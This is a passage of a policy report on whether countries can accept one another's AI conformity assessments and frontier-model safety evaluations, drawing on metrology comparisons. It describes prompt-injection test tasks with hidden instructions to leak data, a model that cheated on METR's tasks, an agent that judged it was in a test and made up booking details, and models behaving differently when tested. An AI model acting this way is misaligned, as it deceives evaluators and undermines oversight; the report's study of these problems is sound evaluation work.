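The AI Act is unusual among the laws that recognition agreements cover because it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An assessor of electrical equipment can measure whether a casing gets too hot. But the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and an assessor has to understand discrimination law to check this properly.

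EU equality law has no fixed ratio like the limits of 0.80 and 0.90 in the earlier example, so the task is harder than that example suggested. A criterion that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Suppose the CV software shortlists fewer women because it gives lower scores to people with career breaks. A hospital hiring a surgeon might be able to justify preferring recent practice, while a hotel hiring a receptionist probably could not. The ratio could be 0.85 in both cases. No assessor can decide for every future employer whether the preference is justified, and an assessor in A who has never worked with European case law is likely to judge this less well than one in B.

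The assessor could still establish most of the facts. It could measure the ratio, identify career breaks as the cause and test how the ratio changes when the software ignores them. The regulator in B could accept these foreign findings and decide the legal question itself. This is less than Article 39 allows, since a notified body also issues a certificate of conformity. But the EU might agree to it more readily, and it is already possible without a treaty for the CV software, which needs no notified body.

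Testing whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Omnibus widened the legal basis for using it to detect bias, subject to strict safeguards, but that basis names providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system). An independent assessor in A would have to work within their permission and comply with the EU's data-protection rules. It might be simpler to run the test in B and send only the results abroad.

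Some duties belong to the deployer and depend on local circumstances. A ministry in B that wants to use the software to hire civil servants must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. It has to consider who will apply, what could go wrong for them and who will handle their complaints. The ministry can learn from an assessment done in A how the software behaves, but not how its own recruiters will use it.

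More detailed standards could reduce how much judgement assessors need. For recruitment software, a standard could specify which groups to compare, how many CVs to use and when a provider must investigate a difference. Foreign assessors could learn to apply such a standard, just as laboratories learned the EU's rules for radios. However, companies might then do only what the standard lists and ignore a form of discrimination that nobody had thought of when it was written.

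A certificate under the AI Act also doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim. A woman whom the software ranked too low could sue in B, and the court would apply B's equality law regardless of who had assessed the software. The court could therefore correct a foreign assessor's mistake about discrimination, but only if she suspected that the ranking was unfair and could get the evidence.

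## Can safety evaluations of frontier models be accepted across borders?

The CV software runs on a frontier model from another country. The EU's conformity assessments do not cover such models, but government institutes do test them. Suppose the institute in country A has spent six weeks testing whether this model could help someone break into computer networks, and has found little cause for concern. The institute in country B has fewer staff and would like to use this finding instead of repeating the work.

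### A network with no duty to accept results

Both institutes might belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments launched it in Seoul in May 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It first met in San Francisco that November and took its present name in December 2025. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, the network has refocused on the science of evaluation.

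The members compare methods and test models together, but they have no duty to accept one another's results. They also have their own reasons for taking part. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST. The center wants the network's work to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A government with these aims might adopt a good test from abroad, but it would be less likely to let a foreign institute decide whether an American model is safe.

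Before the network first met, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, suggested that members could go further and recognise one another's evaluations. According to *Safer together*, an article presenting its ideas, a model that one institute had tested would then "gain credibility across the entire network", and developers and institutes would avoid paying for the same work twice. Credibility is a modest gain, since an institute could find another country's test credible and still run its own.

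The article also suggests that institutes specialise, but warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas of safety "could be highly costly", because political tensions could end the cooperation. The warning applies to recognition too. If B could no longer rely on A, it would need its own testers, as EASA did after the 737 MAX crashes.

### What the joint tests found

The network published its third joint test in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. The test covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, stresses that the participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, not to rank models.

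*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran the main tests itself. Other members helped translate the 156 tasks and their tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, and then judged what the agents had done. This part of the exercise therefore compared languages and human judges more than it compared laboratories.

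In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed these if it ignored the instruction and still completed the request. Depending on the language, a large closed-weight model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, and a smaller open model passed 14% to 35%.

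A higher pass rate did not always mean a safer agent. In tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results suspected that the model was less able to follow hidden instructions in Farsi, since both agents often failed to operate the translated tools. If B accepted this result as evidence of safety, it would be relying on a weakness that the developer might fix in the next version.

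People also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two further AI models acted as judges. Again depending on the language, one judge's pass or fail decisions differed from the human ones in 15–36% of tasks, and the other's in 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, which the network calls Model E and Model F. The agents had to find hidden pieces of text by breaking into systems or cracking codes. The institutes began with common settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test set affected the results most, while removing a tool or rewording the instructions had little effect.

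Results also varied by chance between attempts at the same task. In one set of 79 tasks, Model E had both successes and failures on 39 tasks, and Model F on 45. Two institutes that tried each task only once could therefore have reported different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than the models' lack of ability. One task gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable model might have found a way around them. Any institute that reused the tasks without reading the transcripts would have repeated the errors.

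The report itself is inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to the detailed analysis, high temperatures reduced Model E's success and hardly affected Model F, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. A foreign regulator who read only the list would probably draw the wrong conclusion about both.

Singapore and South Korea later tested more directly whether two institutes get the same answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday tasks, such as arranging a meeting without revealing to the guests that the company may sue them. Both institutes gave the tasks to the same three models, ten times each, and used the same criteria and AI judge. But each institute built its own testing software and simulated workplace.

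On the six tasks Singapore designed, one model did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore but only 21 of 60 in Korea. Nearly all of the gap was in correctness. The model handled data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, so B could have relied on either institute on data safety. On the Korean tasks, the two institutes disagreed about which model met the most criteria for correct work.

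The study can't show which difference between the two set-ups was responsible. In Korea, the agent had to call a special tool to ask the simulated user a question, whereas in Singapore the agent and the simulated user took turns. Korea connected some agents to live services, and Singapore used local or imitation ones. The institutes also set different limits on how long a run could last. Singapore left 17 unfinished runs out of its figures for the Korean tasks, while Korea had none.

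Both exercises tested unnamed models. This makes sense for research on methods, but a regulator therefore can't apply the scores to any product on its market.

### What the members have agreed

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI, evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check their results for errors, report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

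These points are general enough for institutes with very different methods to accept. The members left harder questions open, including how much information to share and whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm.

More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It draws on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft guide to automated benchmark tests, for three principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It also refers evaluators to the draft for much of the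 technical detail.

Suppose an evaluator in A wants to know how much the model inside the CV software knows about hacking. Under the guidance, the evaluator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Decide what to measure and why. "Hacking ability" is too vague, but an evaluator can measure how well a model answers questions about flaws in web servers.
2. Choose a test. The evaluator checks that the questions fit the purpose, that the best models don't already answer nearly all of them, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
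3. Write down the procedure. The evaluator must grade every model in the same way, but may prompt each one differently if the aim is to find its best performance.
4. Improve the prompts and settings on one part of the questions, and keep another part for the final score. With 200 questions, the evaluator might use 5 to explore, 145 to make adjustments and 50 for the score.
5. Start with small trial runs, then run the full test. The evaluator keeps the complete answers and grades, along with the versions of the model and the test.
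6. Look for faults. The evaluator reads transcripts, checks whether the model found the answers online and compares the score with the developer's own figures.

Separating the questions in step 4 prevents the evaluator from tuning the prompts to the final 50. If the model then answers 20 of those 50 correctly, it scores 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%, so a score of 50% from an institute in B on a similar test would not contradict A's result.

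The guidance would help B most by making A's work easier to check. B's institute could read the records, find the prompts A used and rerun a few questions. It would not have to accept A's score. Following the guidance also does not show that an evaluator is competent.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do when answering questions. It excludes several kinds of test needed to judge severe risk.

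| Excluded test | What it could tell B about the model |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic evaluation | Whether the model can carry out a whole attack with tools, instead of only answering questions about one |
| Safeguard test | Whether an attacker can get around the protections against misuse |
| Propensity evaluation | How likely the model is to behave in a harmful way |
| Human-uplift study | Whether people achieve more with the model than with an internet search |
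| Expert assessment | Whether the model does specialised work at a professional level |

The guidance also leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. Suppose A and B both accept that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly. To decide whether the model is dangerous, they would need to know whether the answers helped with the difficult parts of an attack, whether ordinary users could get past the safeguards, and how much damage an attacker could do. The members have not agreed on a common method for assessing these things.

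B could therefore accept A's measurement under the guidance, but accepting A's conclusion that the model was safe enough to release would mean relying on A's methods and A's view of how much risk is tolerable. The gap may narrow, since the members plan to work on further guidance, particularly on agents, but agreeing on how to test agents would not settle how to interpret their scores.

Evaluators can find guidance elsewhere for some of the excluded tests. For example, the network refers those testing agents to NIST AI 800-2 and other guides. But if two institutes choose different guides, their results may be hard to compare.

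### One model, three very different results

In June 2026, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

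Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. It broke the rules or used loopholes instead of doing the work as intended. The evaluators therefore had to decide how to count those attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on their choice, according to R&D World:

| How the evaluators count cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
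| They discard the attempt | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

Each rule has some justification. Counting cheating as failure seems reasonable because the model hasn't done the task, but it might have done the task honestly if it had found no loophole, in which case the 11.3 hours would be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

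Suppose B required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above a hypothetical limit of 24 hours. Sol would fall below the limit under the usual rule and above it under the other two, even though the model and the tasks were the same. B's regulator could not safely accept a foreign evaluator's figure of 11.3 hours without knowing which rule produced it. If it had the transcripts, it could apply its own rule without rerunning the tests.

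### Reasons to doubt a foreign evaluation

B's institute may suspect that a model scored poorly because A's elicitation was poor. Elicitation means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. In the 2025 hacking tests, the institutes doubled one model's token budget, the limit on how much text it could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small units of text). This barely improved its results. But the network's guidance cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks, so a budget that is enough for one model can evidently be too small for another.

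A could answer this doubt by reporting what it tried, what it spent and how the score changed with more effort. If the score was still rising when A stopped, B would have good reason to continue. B could also give two of its own engineers a week to beat A's score. Elicitation matters less when A's finding is alarming, because B doesn't need to ask whether a better prompt would have helped if the model has already completed a realistic attack without cheating.

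Access to the model can be just as important, and developers decide who gets it. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. An institute with an ordinary customer account might see mostly refusals and learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI had also shared sensitive information, so its communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. A reader abroad can't tell whether their review changed anything important.

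Evaluators can at least list the access they had, as METR did. Governments could also ask developers to give any institute that checks an evaluation the same access the first evaluator had. If the developer refuses, B could send its own test questions to A, or send staff to watch A run them. Developers have a legitimate interest in removing trade secrets from a report, but B could accept such cuts more easily if the evaluator stated what kind of material it had removed and kept the final say over its conclusions.

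The model may also have changed since A tested it. Like a Common Criteria certificate, A's finding covers only one version, and a product name doesn't always identify that version. A developer can update a model under the same name, and another company may host it in a compressed form. The network warns in its guidance that providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". A developer can also alter the filters around a model without changing the model, so A's findings about safeguards may go out of date before its findings about capabilities.

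To deal with this, A would record the exact version, provider and settings. B could then test each release that people in B use with a small set of questions, much as a laboratory could retest the CV software. This check can miss changes in abilities that the questions don't cover, so B should also ask the developer what it has changed.

Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to deal with. In one run that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent could not open a flight-booking website, concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment" and decided to make up the reservation details. The two institutes rarely saw agents say such things, and only in the flight-booking task. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers can't yet measure how often this happens.

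Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning where they have access to it, and report any remark that suggests it noticed the test. Recognition between countries makes the problem worse in one respect, because if ten countries rely on a single test environment in A, a model that recognises it as a test could mislead all ten. The separately built environments in Singapore and Korea offer some protection against this, though they made the scores harder to compare. B therefore has a reason to build at least a few tests of its own rather than copy A's.

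Finally, A may be unable to publish what it found. A full report on a hacking or biological-weapons test could show people how to misuse the model, and published test questions could end up in the training data of later models. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous data and techniques for getting around safeguards.

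Partial disclosure could work in layers. A would publish the model version, the kind and number of tasks, and the score with its uncertainty. Staff with security clearance in B could choose transcripts at random and read them, perhaps only at A's offices. A would keep the most dangerous material to itself. This would let B check for cheating, technical faults and strange scoring decisions without receiving the full test. A government that A does not trust with the transcripts would see only the public layer and could not make these checks.

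### Sharing evidence or accepting a verdict

The network's members have so far mostly shared methods and evidence. When Singapore and Korea tested the same models, neither promised to treat the other's result as its own. Canada's 2026 agreements with South Korea and the United Kingdom are also closer to sharing than to mutual recognition, since the AI safety institutes in these three countries can't approve or ban a model.

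B could go further and accept A's score as a measurement, as it could with the shortlisting ratio. This seems realistic for automated tests if A supplies its records and B occasionally reruns a sample. That alone would save B a good deal of work, leaving time for questions that A had no reason to ask, such as how the model behaves in B's language.

In the EU, the AI Office can already consider foreign evaluations as evidence. The network's guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. A foreign evaluator who followed the guidance would probably find it easier to give the Office the evidence it needs.

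If B accepted A's verdict, it would treat the model as safe enough because A does. The Future Society's proposal could lead to this if "credibility" became a reason for nobody else to examine the model. For a small country with no evaluators, a foreign verdict may still be better than none, particularly if developers replace their models faster than the country could learn to test them. But the country would also be accepting A's choices about cheating, elicitation and tolerable risk, which A may have made with its own economy and enemies in mind.

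B can respond differently to reports of danger and reports of safety. When A reports a serious danger, B could act quickly, for example by keeping the model out of government networks while its own staff examine the evidence. When A reports that a model is safe, B could ask for the transcripts before accepting the finding. Acting on a false alarm would delay B by perhaps a few weeks, whereas accepting false reassurance could leave a dangerous model in use.

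## What could serve as the common reference for AI measurements?

The institute in country B can check an evaluation from A by reading the transcripts, but it would have to repeat this for every new report. The two institutes could also measure the same thing and compare results to find out whether their measurements generally agree. National laboratories have long done this for mass, length and voltage, and on that basis they accept one another's results.

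### How countries compare their kilograms

Most industrial countries have a national institute of metrology (measurement science) that maintains the country's standards for physical units, such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain. A factory can trust its scale because someone calibrated it against a better instrument, in a chain of calibrations that leads back to such an institute.

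Regulators did not always accept a foreign chain. Henson recounts in *The CIPM MRA* (2015) that many American regulators wanted calibrations traceable to NIST in particular, so foreign manufacturers had to spend extra time and money. From the early 1980s, the institutes of the major trading nations signed separate agreements with NIST. But a hundred institutes would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair, and small countries would struggle to get the larger institutes' attention.

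In October 1999, directors of measurement institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed a single mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), known as the CIPM MRA after the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which drew it up. According to CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), the arrangement is not a treaty and has no binding legal effect. Each institute is solely responsible for its own measurements. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates the system but takes no responsibility for the institutes' results, so no central body certifies them.

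The institutes rely on key comparisons, in which several of them measure the same object, or measure different objects that one laboratory then compares directly. A pilot institute writes the protocol, collects the results and calculates a reference value from them. Each participant's degree of equivalence is its deviation from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. Expanded uncertainty is a margin that gives about 95% confidence, and laboratories often approximate it as twice the standard uncertainty.

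The rules in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) make it hard to hide a bad result. If a laboratory's result looks anomalous, the pilot institute asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the anomaly, so the laboratory can't just move its answer towards the others. It can withdraw the result only if the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a fault in the object being measured.

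Institutes don't all have to measure the same object. Regions run their own comparisons, and BIPM recommends that at least two participants from the worldwide comparison join each one. These participants' results link each regional comparison to the worldwide reference value.

A public database lists the comparisons and what each institute claims it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from the institute's region and at least one other region review each claim. If a comparison contradicts a claim and the institute hasn't solved the problem within six months, the claim is no longer publicly visible. At the end of 2025, the database held 1,259 key comparisons and 26,157 claims, according to BIPM. A regulator can look these up without anyone's permission, whereas accreditation bodies keep their peer evaluation reports confidential.

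The arrangement doesn't bind regulators, but some authorities rely on it. Henson describes two oil platforms, with about 10,000 measuring instruments, that a Korean company built for use in Russia. Russia's metrology institute accepted calibration in Korea because both countries' institutes belonged to the arrangement. Korea's institute estimated that this saved $16 million, though it has an interest in showing its work is valuable.

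### A score for agreement

Laboratories often summarise a comparison in a score called E_n:

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, and U_lab and U_ref are their expanded uncertainties. An absolute value of at most 1 counts as agreement. The formula assumes that the errors in the two results are independent, so the laboratory's own measurements should not be used to calculate the reference value.

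Suppose the institutes in A and B each run the same model 200 times on a set of hacking tasks. The model is frozen, meaning nobody changes it during the comparison. It succeeded in 50% of 2,000 separate runs by a pilot institute. It succeeds in 42% of A's runs and 55% of B's.

If the runs are independent, the standard error of a success rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A, this is √(0.42 × 0.58/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so U_lab is 7.0 points.

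| | Institute A | Institute B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs out of 200 | 84 (42%) | 110 (55%) |
| Difference from the reference | −8 points | +5 points |
| U_lab | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| U_ref | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| E_n | −1.09 | 0.68 |
| Result | Disagrees | Agrees |

A now has to look for the cause, which could be a broken tool, a short time limit, poor prompts or bad luck. An institute with a sound method would fail about 5% of the time, so if ten such institutes took part, the chance that at least one failed would be roughly 37%.

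B's pass is weak evidence too. If an institute's method always lowered the model's success rate by five points, a comparison with 200 runs would detect this only about one time in four. With 2,000 runs, it would do so almost nine times in ten. An institute can even pass by making fewer runs. One that made only 20 and found a success rate of 40% would score −0.45, although its result is further from the reference than A's. A regulator should therefore look at the uncertainty as well as the score.

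E_n also treats errors in both directions alike, although they have different consequences in safety testing. An institute whose results are too low will tend to miss dangerous capabilities, so B has more reason to worry about a score of −1.09 than one of +1.09.

### Shared tasks and different set-ups

In practice, the 200 runs would rarely be independent, because each institute would more likely run 20 tasks ten times each. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on ten of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other ten. Its average is still 50%, but results vary less between sets of 200 runs because every institute gets the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. U_lab falls to about 4.2 points. If the pilot institute used the same tasks, B's score rises from 0.68 to 1.12, and B no longer agrees with the reference.

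The same tasks give a much less certain estimate of how well the model would do on other hacking tasks of this kind. The expanded uncertainty of that estimate is about 18 points, because twenty tasks are a small sample. The institutes could therefore agree closely on the model's score and still know little about its general ability at such tasks. An evaluation report should state which of the two uncertainties it gives.

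The simple calculation also leaves out elicitation, because A's margin of 7.0 points covers only chance and not A's choice of prompts, tools and token budget. Metrologists list each source of error and its size in an uncertainty budget, and an AI institute could do something similar by repeating part of the test with several reasonable set-ups. If the choice of set-up added a standard uncertainty of 4 points, A's expanded uncertainty would grow to 10.6 points and its E_n would be −0.74. A would then agree with the reference, but it would have to tell regulators that its results are accurate only to within almost 11 points.

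### How reproducible are AI evaluations now?

Singapore and South Korea's joint study of data leaks allows a rough check of whether two countries' measurements agree. One model succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore but only 21 of 60 in Korea. The study had no reference value, but BIPM notes that metrologists sometimes do without one for technical reasons and compare institutes in pairs. With simple binomial uncertainties, the E_n for the two results is about 1.32, which is above 1 and so indicates that they disagree.

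The two institutes' results for data safety alone agreed closely, but the formula wrongly gives Singapore's perfect score an uncertainty of zero. A model that passes 60 independent runs could still fail up to about 5% of the time. To measure rare but serious failures, institutes would need many more runs and a better formula.

This is one model on six tasks, so it can't show how reproducible AI evaluations are in general. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI evaluation as a field to a "wild-west" of incomparable results and finds little metrology in it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that current ways of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, if B wanted to keep out models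 that succeed on more than 60% of the hacking tasks, it could set its limit for test scores closer to 60% once it knew the scores were accurate to within 3 points instead of 11.

Better statistics would help even before institutes have a common reference. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites a 2026 NIST technical report on statistical models for AI evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish their results for each test item in a standard format. With those data, institute B could see whether its results differ from institute A's on every task or only on the three that need a web browser.

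The network's joint exercises so far most resemble what metrologists call pilot studies. Institutes run these to work out how to measure something new or to train staff, and BIPM doesn't normally consider them enough to support an institute's claims about what it can measure.

### What an AI reference would contain

For an AI version of a key comparison, the institutes would need more than a shared benchmark.

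| Component | Purpose | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reference models | Everyone measures the same object | The models soon become much weaker than the newest ones |
| Sealed task sets, renewed regularly | Developers can't train models on the answers | New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Fixed scoring rules | The same behaviour gets the same score | Some answers still need human judgement |
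| Logged runs | Other institutes can look for cheating and technical faults | Logs of dangerous tasks must stay secret |
| Version identifiers | Readers know which model, tasks, software and rules produced a score | Developers of closed models may not disclose every change |
| Expiry dates | Nobody relies on an old result indefinitely | It is hard to predict when a test will become too easy |

The reference models would need open weights, meaning that institutes can copy the model's files and run them on their own computers. If they used a commercial model over the internet, its developer could change or withdraw it partway through the comparison. Each institute can check that it has the right files by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the files are altered. Files don't wear out as metal reference weights do, and they don't have to be shipped between countries. The same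 files can still produce slightly different answers on different hardware, so the institutes should also record which hardware they use.

They would also want several models of different ability. If a model fails every task, all the institutes will report 0% and appear to agree, even if one institute's test software is broken. The most useful models would succeed on roughly half of the tasks, but these may be years behind the frontier, and an institute that gets good results with an old model may not know how to get the best performance out of a new one. Metrologists face a similar problem, and BIPM's protocols have to state which claims a comparison supports, or "how far the light shines". For AI, a comparison that uses questions about hacking should not count as support for an institute's tests of agents that carry out attacks.

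When a task set needs replacing, the institutes could run the frozen models on both the old and the new tasks. If three reference models each score about ten points lower on the new set, it is probably harder, and evaluators can allow for this when they compare scores from different years. The kilogram comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024 are linked in a similar way, through a set of weights at BIPM whose stability the staff can measure. But the adjustment to AI scores might be wrong for a newer model that happens to be good at the kind of task the institutes added.

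Scoring rules need to cover awkward cases in advance, such as the cheating that made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain. Comparisons of time horizons would mean little unless everyone counted attempts that involved cheating the same way.

However, the institutes should not standardize every part of the test. If they all use the same prompts and test software, the comparison shows whether they can follow instructions, and they may all repeat the same mistake. Under BIPM's guidelines, a key comparison should test each participant's own capabilities without requiring identical conditions. An AI comparison could have two rounds. In one, the institutes would use a common set-up, which would reveal faults in how they run it. In the other, they would use their own prompts and tools, which would show how much their elicitation differs.

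The latest such comparison for the kilogram ran from September 2024 to December 2025. An AI comparison could be much faster because nobody has to ship anything, but it would still be too slow to repeat for every new model. It would check the institutes, perhaps once a year, and regulators could rely on the institutes' tests of new models until the next comparison.

### Who could hold the reference?

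Several institutes could keep copies of the frozen models, since the fingerprints would show whether the copies matched. Sealed tasks are harder to share because an institute has to see them to run them. The comparison tasks should therefore be separate from the ones institutes use to test new frontier models, and after each comparison the organisers should assume the comparison tasks are no longer secret. Developers should not hold either set. Each institute could keep its own logs and give a copy to the pilot institute, with stricter limits on access to logs from dangerous tasks.

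A committee of evaluators could agree on the scoring rules, and one organisation could run a public register of versions, results and expiry dates. The organisation would maintain the register, as BIPM maintains its database, but would not approve any model.

The metrology institutes are possible hosts because they already run comparisons and have begun to work on AI. NPL leads a new British centre for AI measurement, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026). In 2024, a researcher from the French institute LNE told other institutes how metrology could help control generative AI, according to BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024). China's market regulator and planning commission have issued a plan for measuring AI, according to Metrology News' *China Unveils National Roadmap to Strengthen AI Metrology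 Capabilities*. The American and Chinese metrology institutes both took part in the latest kilogram comparison, but China does not belong to the network of government AI evaluators.

Metrologists know how to organise a comparison and estimate uncertainty, but most have probably never tested whether a language model can break into a computer. The AI institutes have that experience. NIST has both kinds of expertise, and in Britain NPL and the AI Security Institute already work together on AI assurance.

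### Can laboratories agree on the wrong thing?

AI capability has no stable unit, which is the main objection to borrowing from metrology. A kilogram is the same mass whether the object is steel or silicon, but a score of 50% on one set of hacking tasks may mean something quite different from 50% on another. A model that scores 60% also isn't twice as capable as one that scores 30%.

Institutes could also agree perfectly on an invalid measure, one that doesn't measure what they think it does. If they all used the hacking task with the wrong file name, for example, they would tend to record the same failures, so their results would agree closely. The same could happen with a deception test that really measures whether the model recognises a test. The Singapore Consensus lists deception and power-seeking among the concepts that current assessments often fail to measure accurately.

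People could agree on a reference method by convention, as metrologists have done even for the kilogram. Since May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, and any institute with the right equipment can produce a kilogram from that definition. But *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight measurements behind the new definition were not statistically consistent. The responsible committee decided that institutes should use a "consensus value" until their experiments matched well enough.

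According to BIPM, the consensus value of the kilogram is the plain average of the reference values from the last three comparisons. In March 2026 it moved to 12 micrograms below the old mass scale, or roughly one part in 80 million, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms (BIPM, *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*). Sharing this value lets institutes provide consistent measurements while scientists are still working out why the institutes' results differ.

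This supports only part of the reply. The kilogram's convention settles a tiny disagreement about a quantity that everyone defines in the same way, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable definition of hacking ability. Institutes also measure mass by two very different methods. Some compare a weight with an electromagnetic force, while others work out the mass of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. If both methods give almost the same answer, they are unlikely to share a serious error.

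The octane rating of petrol is a closer parallel. It describes how well a fuel resists knocking, or igniting too early, but the number comes from a particular procedure in a standard test engine. A fuel rated 95 knocks like a mixture of 95% iso-octane and 5% heptane. The test engine differs from modern car engines, so the rating predicts their behaviour imperfectly. Refiners in different countries can still get the same number for the same fuel, and drivers find it useful. An AI score could work like this if its name referred to the procedure, such as "success rate on hacking set 4", rather than to hacking ability in general.

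Unlike petrol, though, a model can adapt to the test, because developers can train it on similar tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Developers would have especially strong reasons to target a reference that many countries use. Sealing the tasks reduces this problem, but developers can still guess what kind of tasks they are.

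The institutes would therefore need to check validity separately from agreement. They could have experts test a few models on realistic copies of company networks to see whether the models with higher scores on the standard tasks also do more damage there. If the scores stopped predicting that damage, the institutes should retire the test, even if every institute still got an E_n close to zero. Country B could use a valid test to compare models and check A's measurements, but it would still have to decide for itself at what score a model is too dangerous.

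## Who would run such a system, and who would be left out?

Someone would have to choose the tests, decide whose measurements count and deal with a country whose assessors pass everything. Accreditation bodies could share this work, as they already do in other fields. Governments could instead set up a small international body that checks national regulators, while those regulators check the companies. Or they could create a central certifier, which would assess AI systems or developers itself.

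| | Network of accreditation bodies | International body that checks countries | Central certifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standards? | Standards organisations such as ISO, and national lawmakers | The international body sets a minimum, and countries can add to it | The certifier, under rules its members agree |
| Who assesses AI? | Accredited auditors and laboratories | National regulators and the assessors they appoint | The certifier's own staff or contractors |
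| Who checks the assessors? | National accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another | National regulators, which the international body examines | The certifier's governing board |
| Who can exclude a member? | The other accreditation bodies | The international body, whose members then restrict trade | The member governments |

### Extending the accreditation network

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, describe companies that don't know which AI rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They cite a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. They want more regulatory interoperability, or deliberate overlap between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into law.

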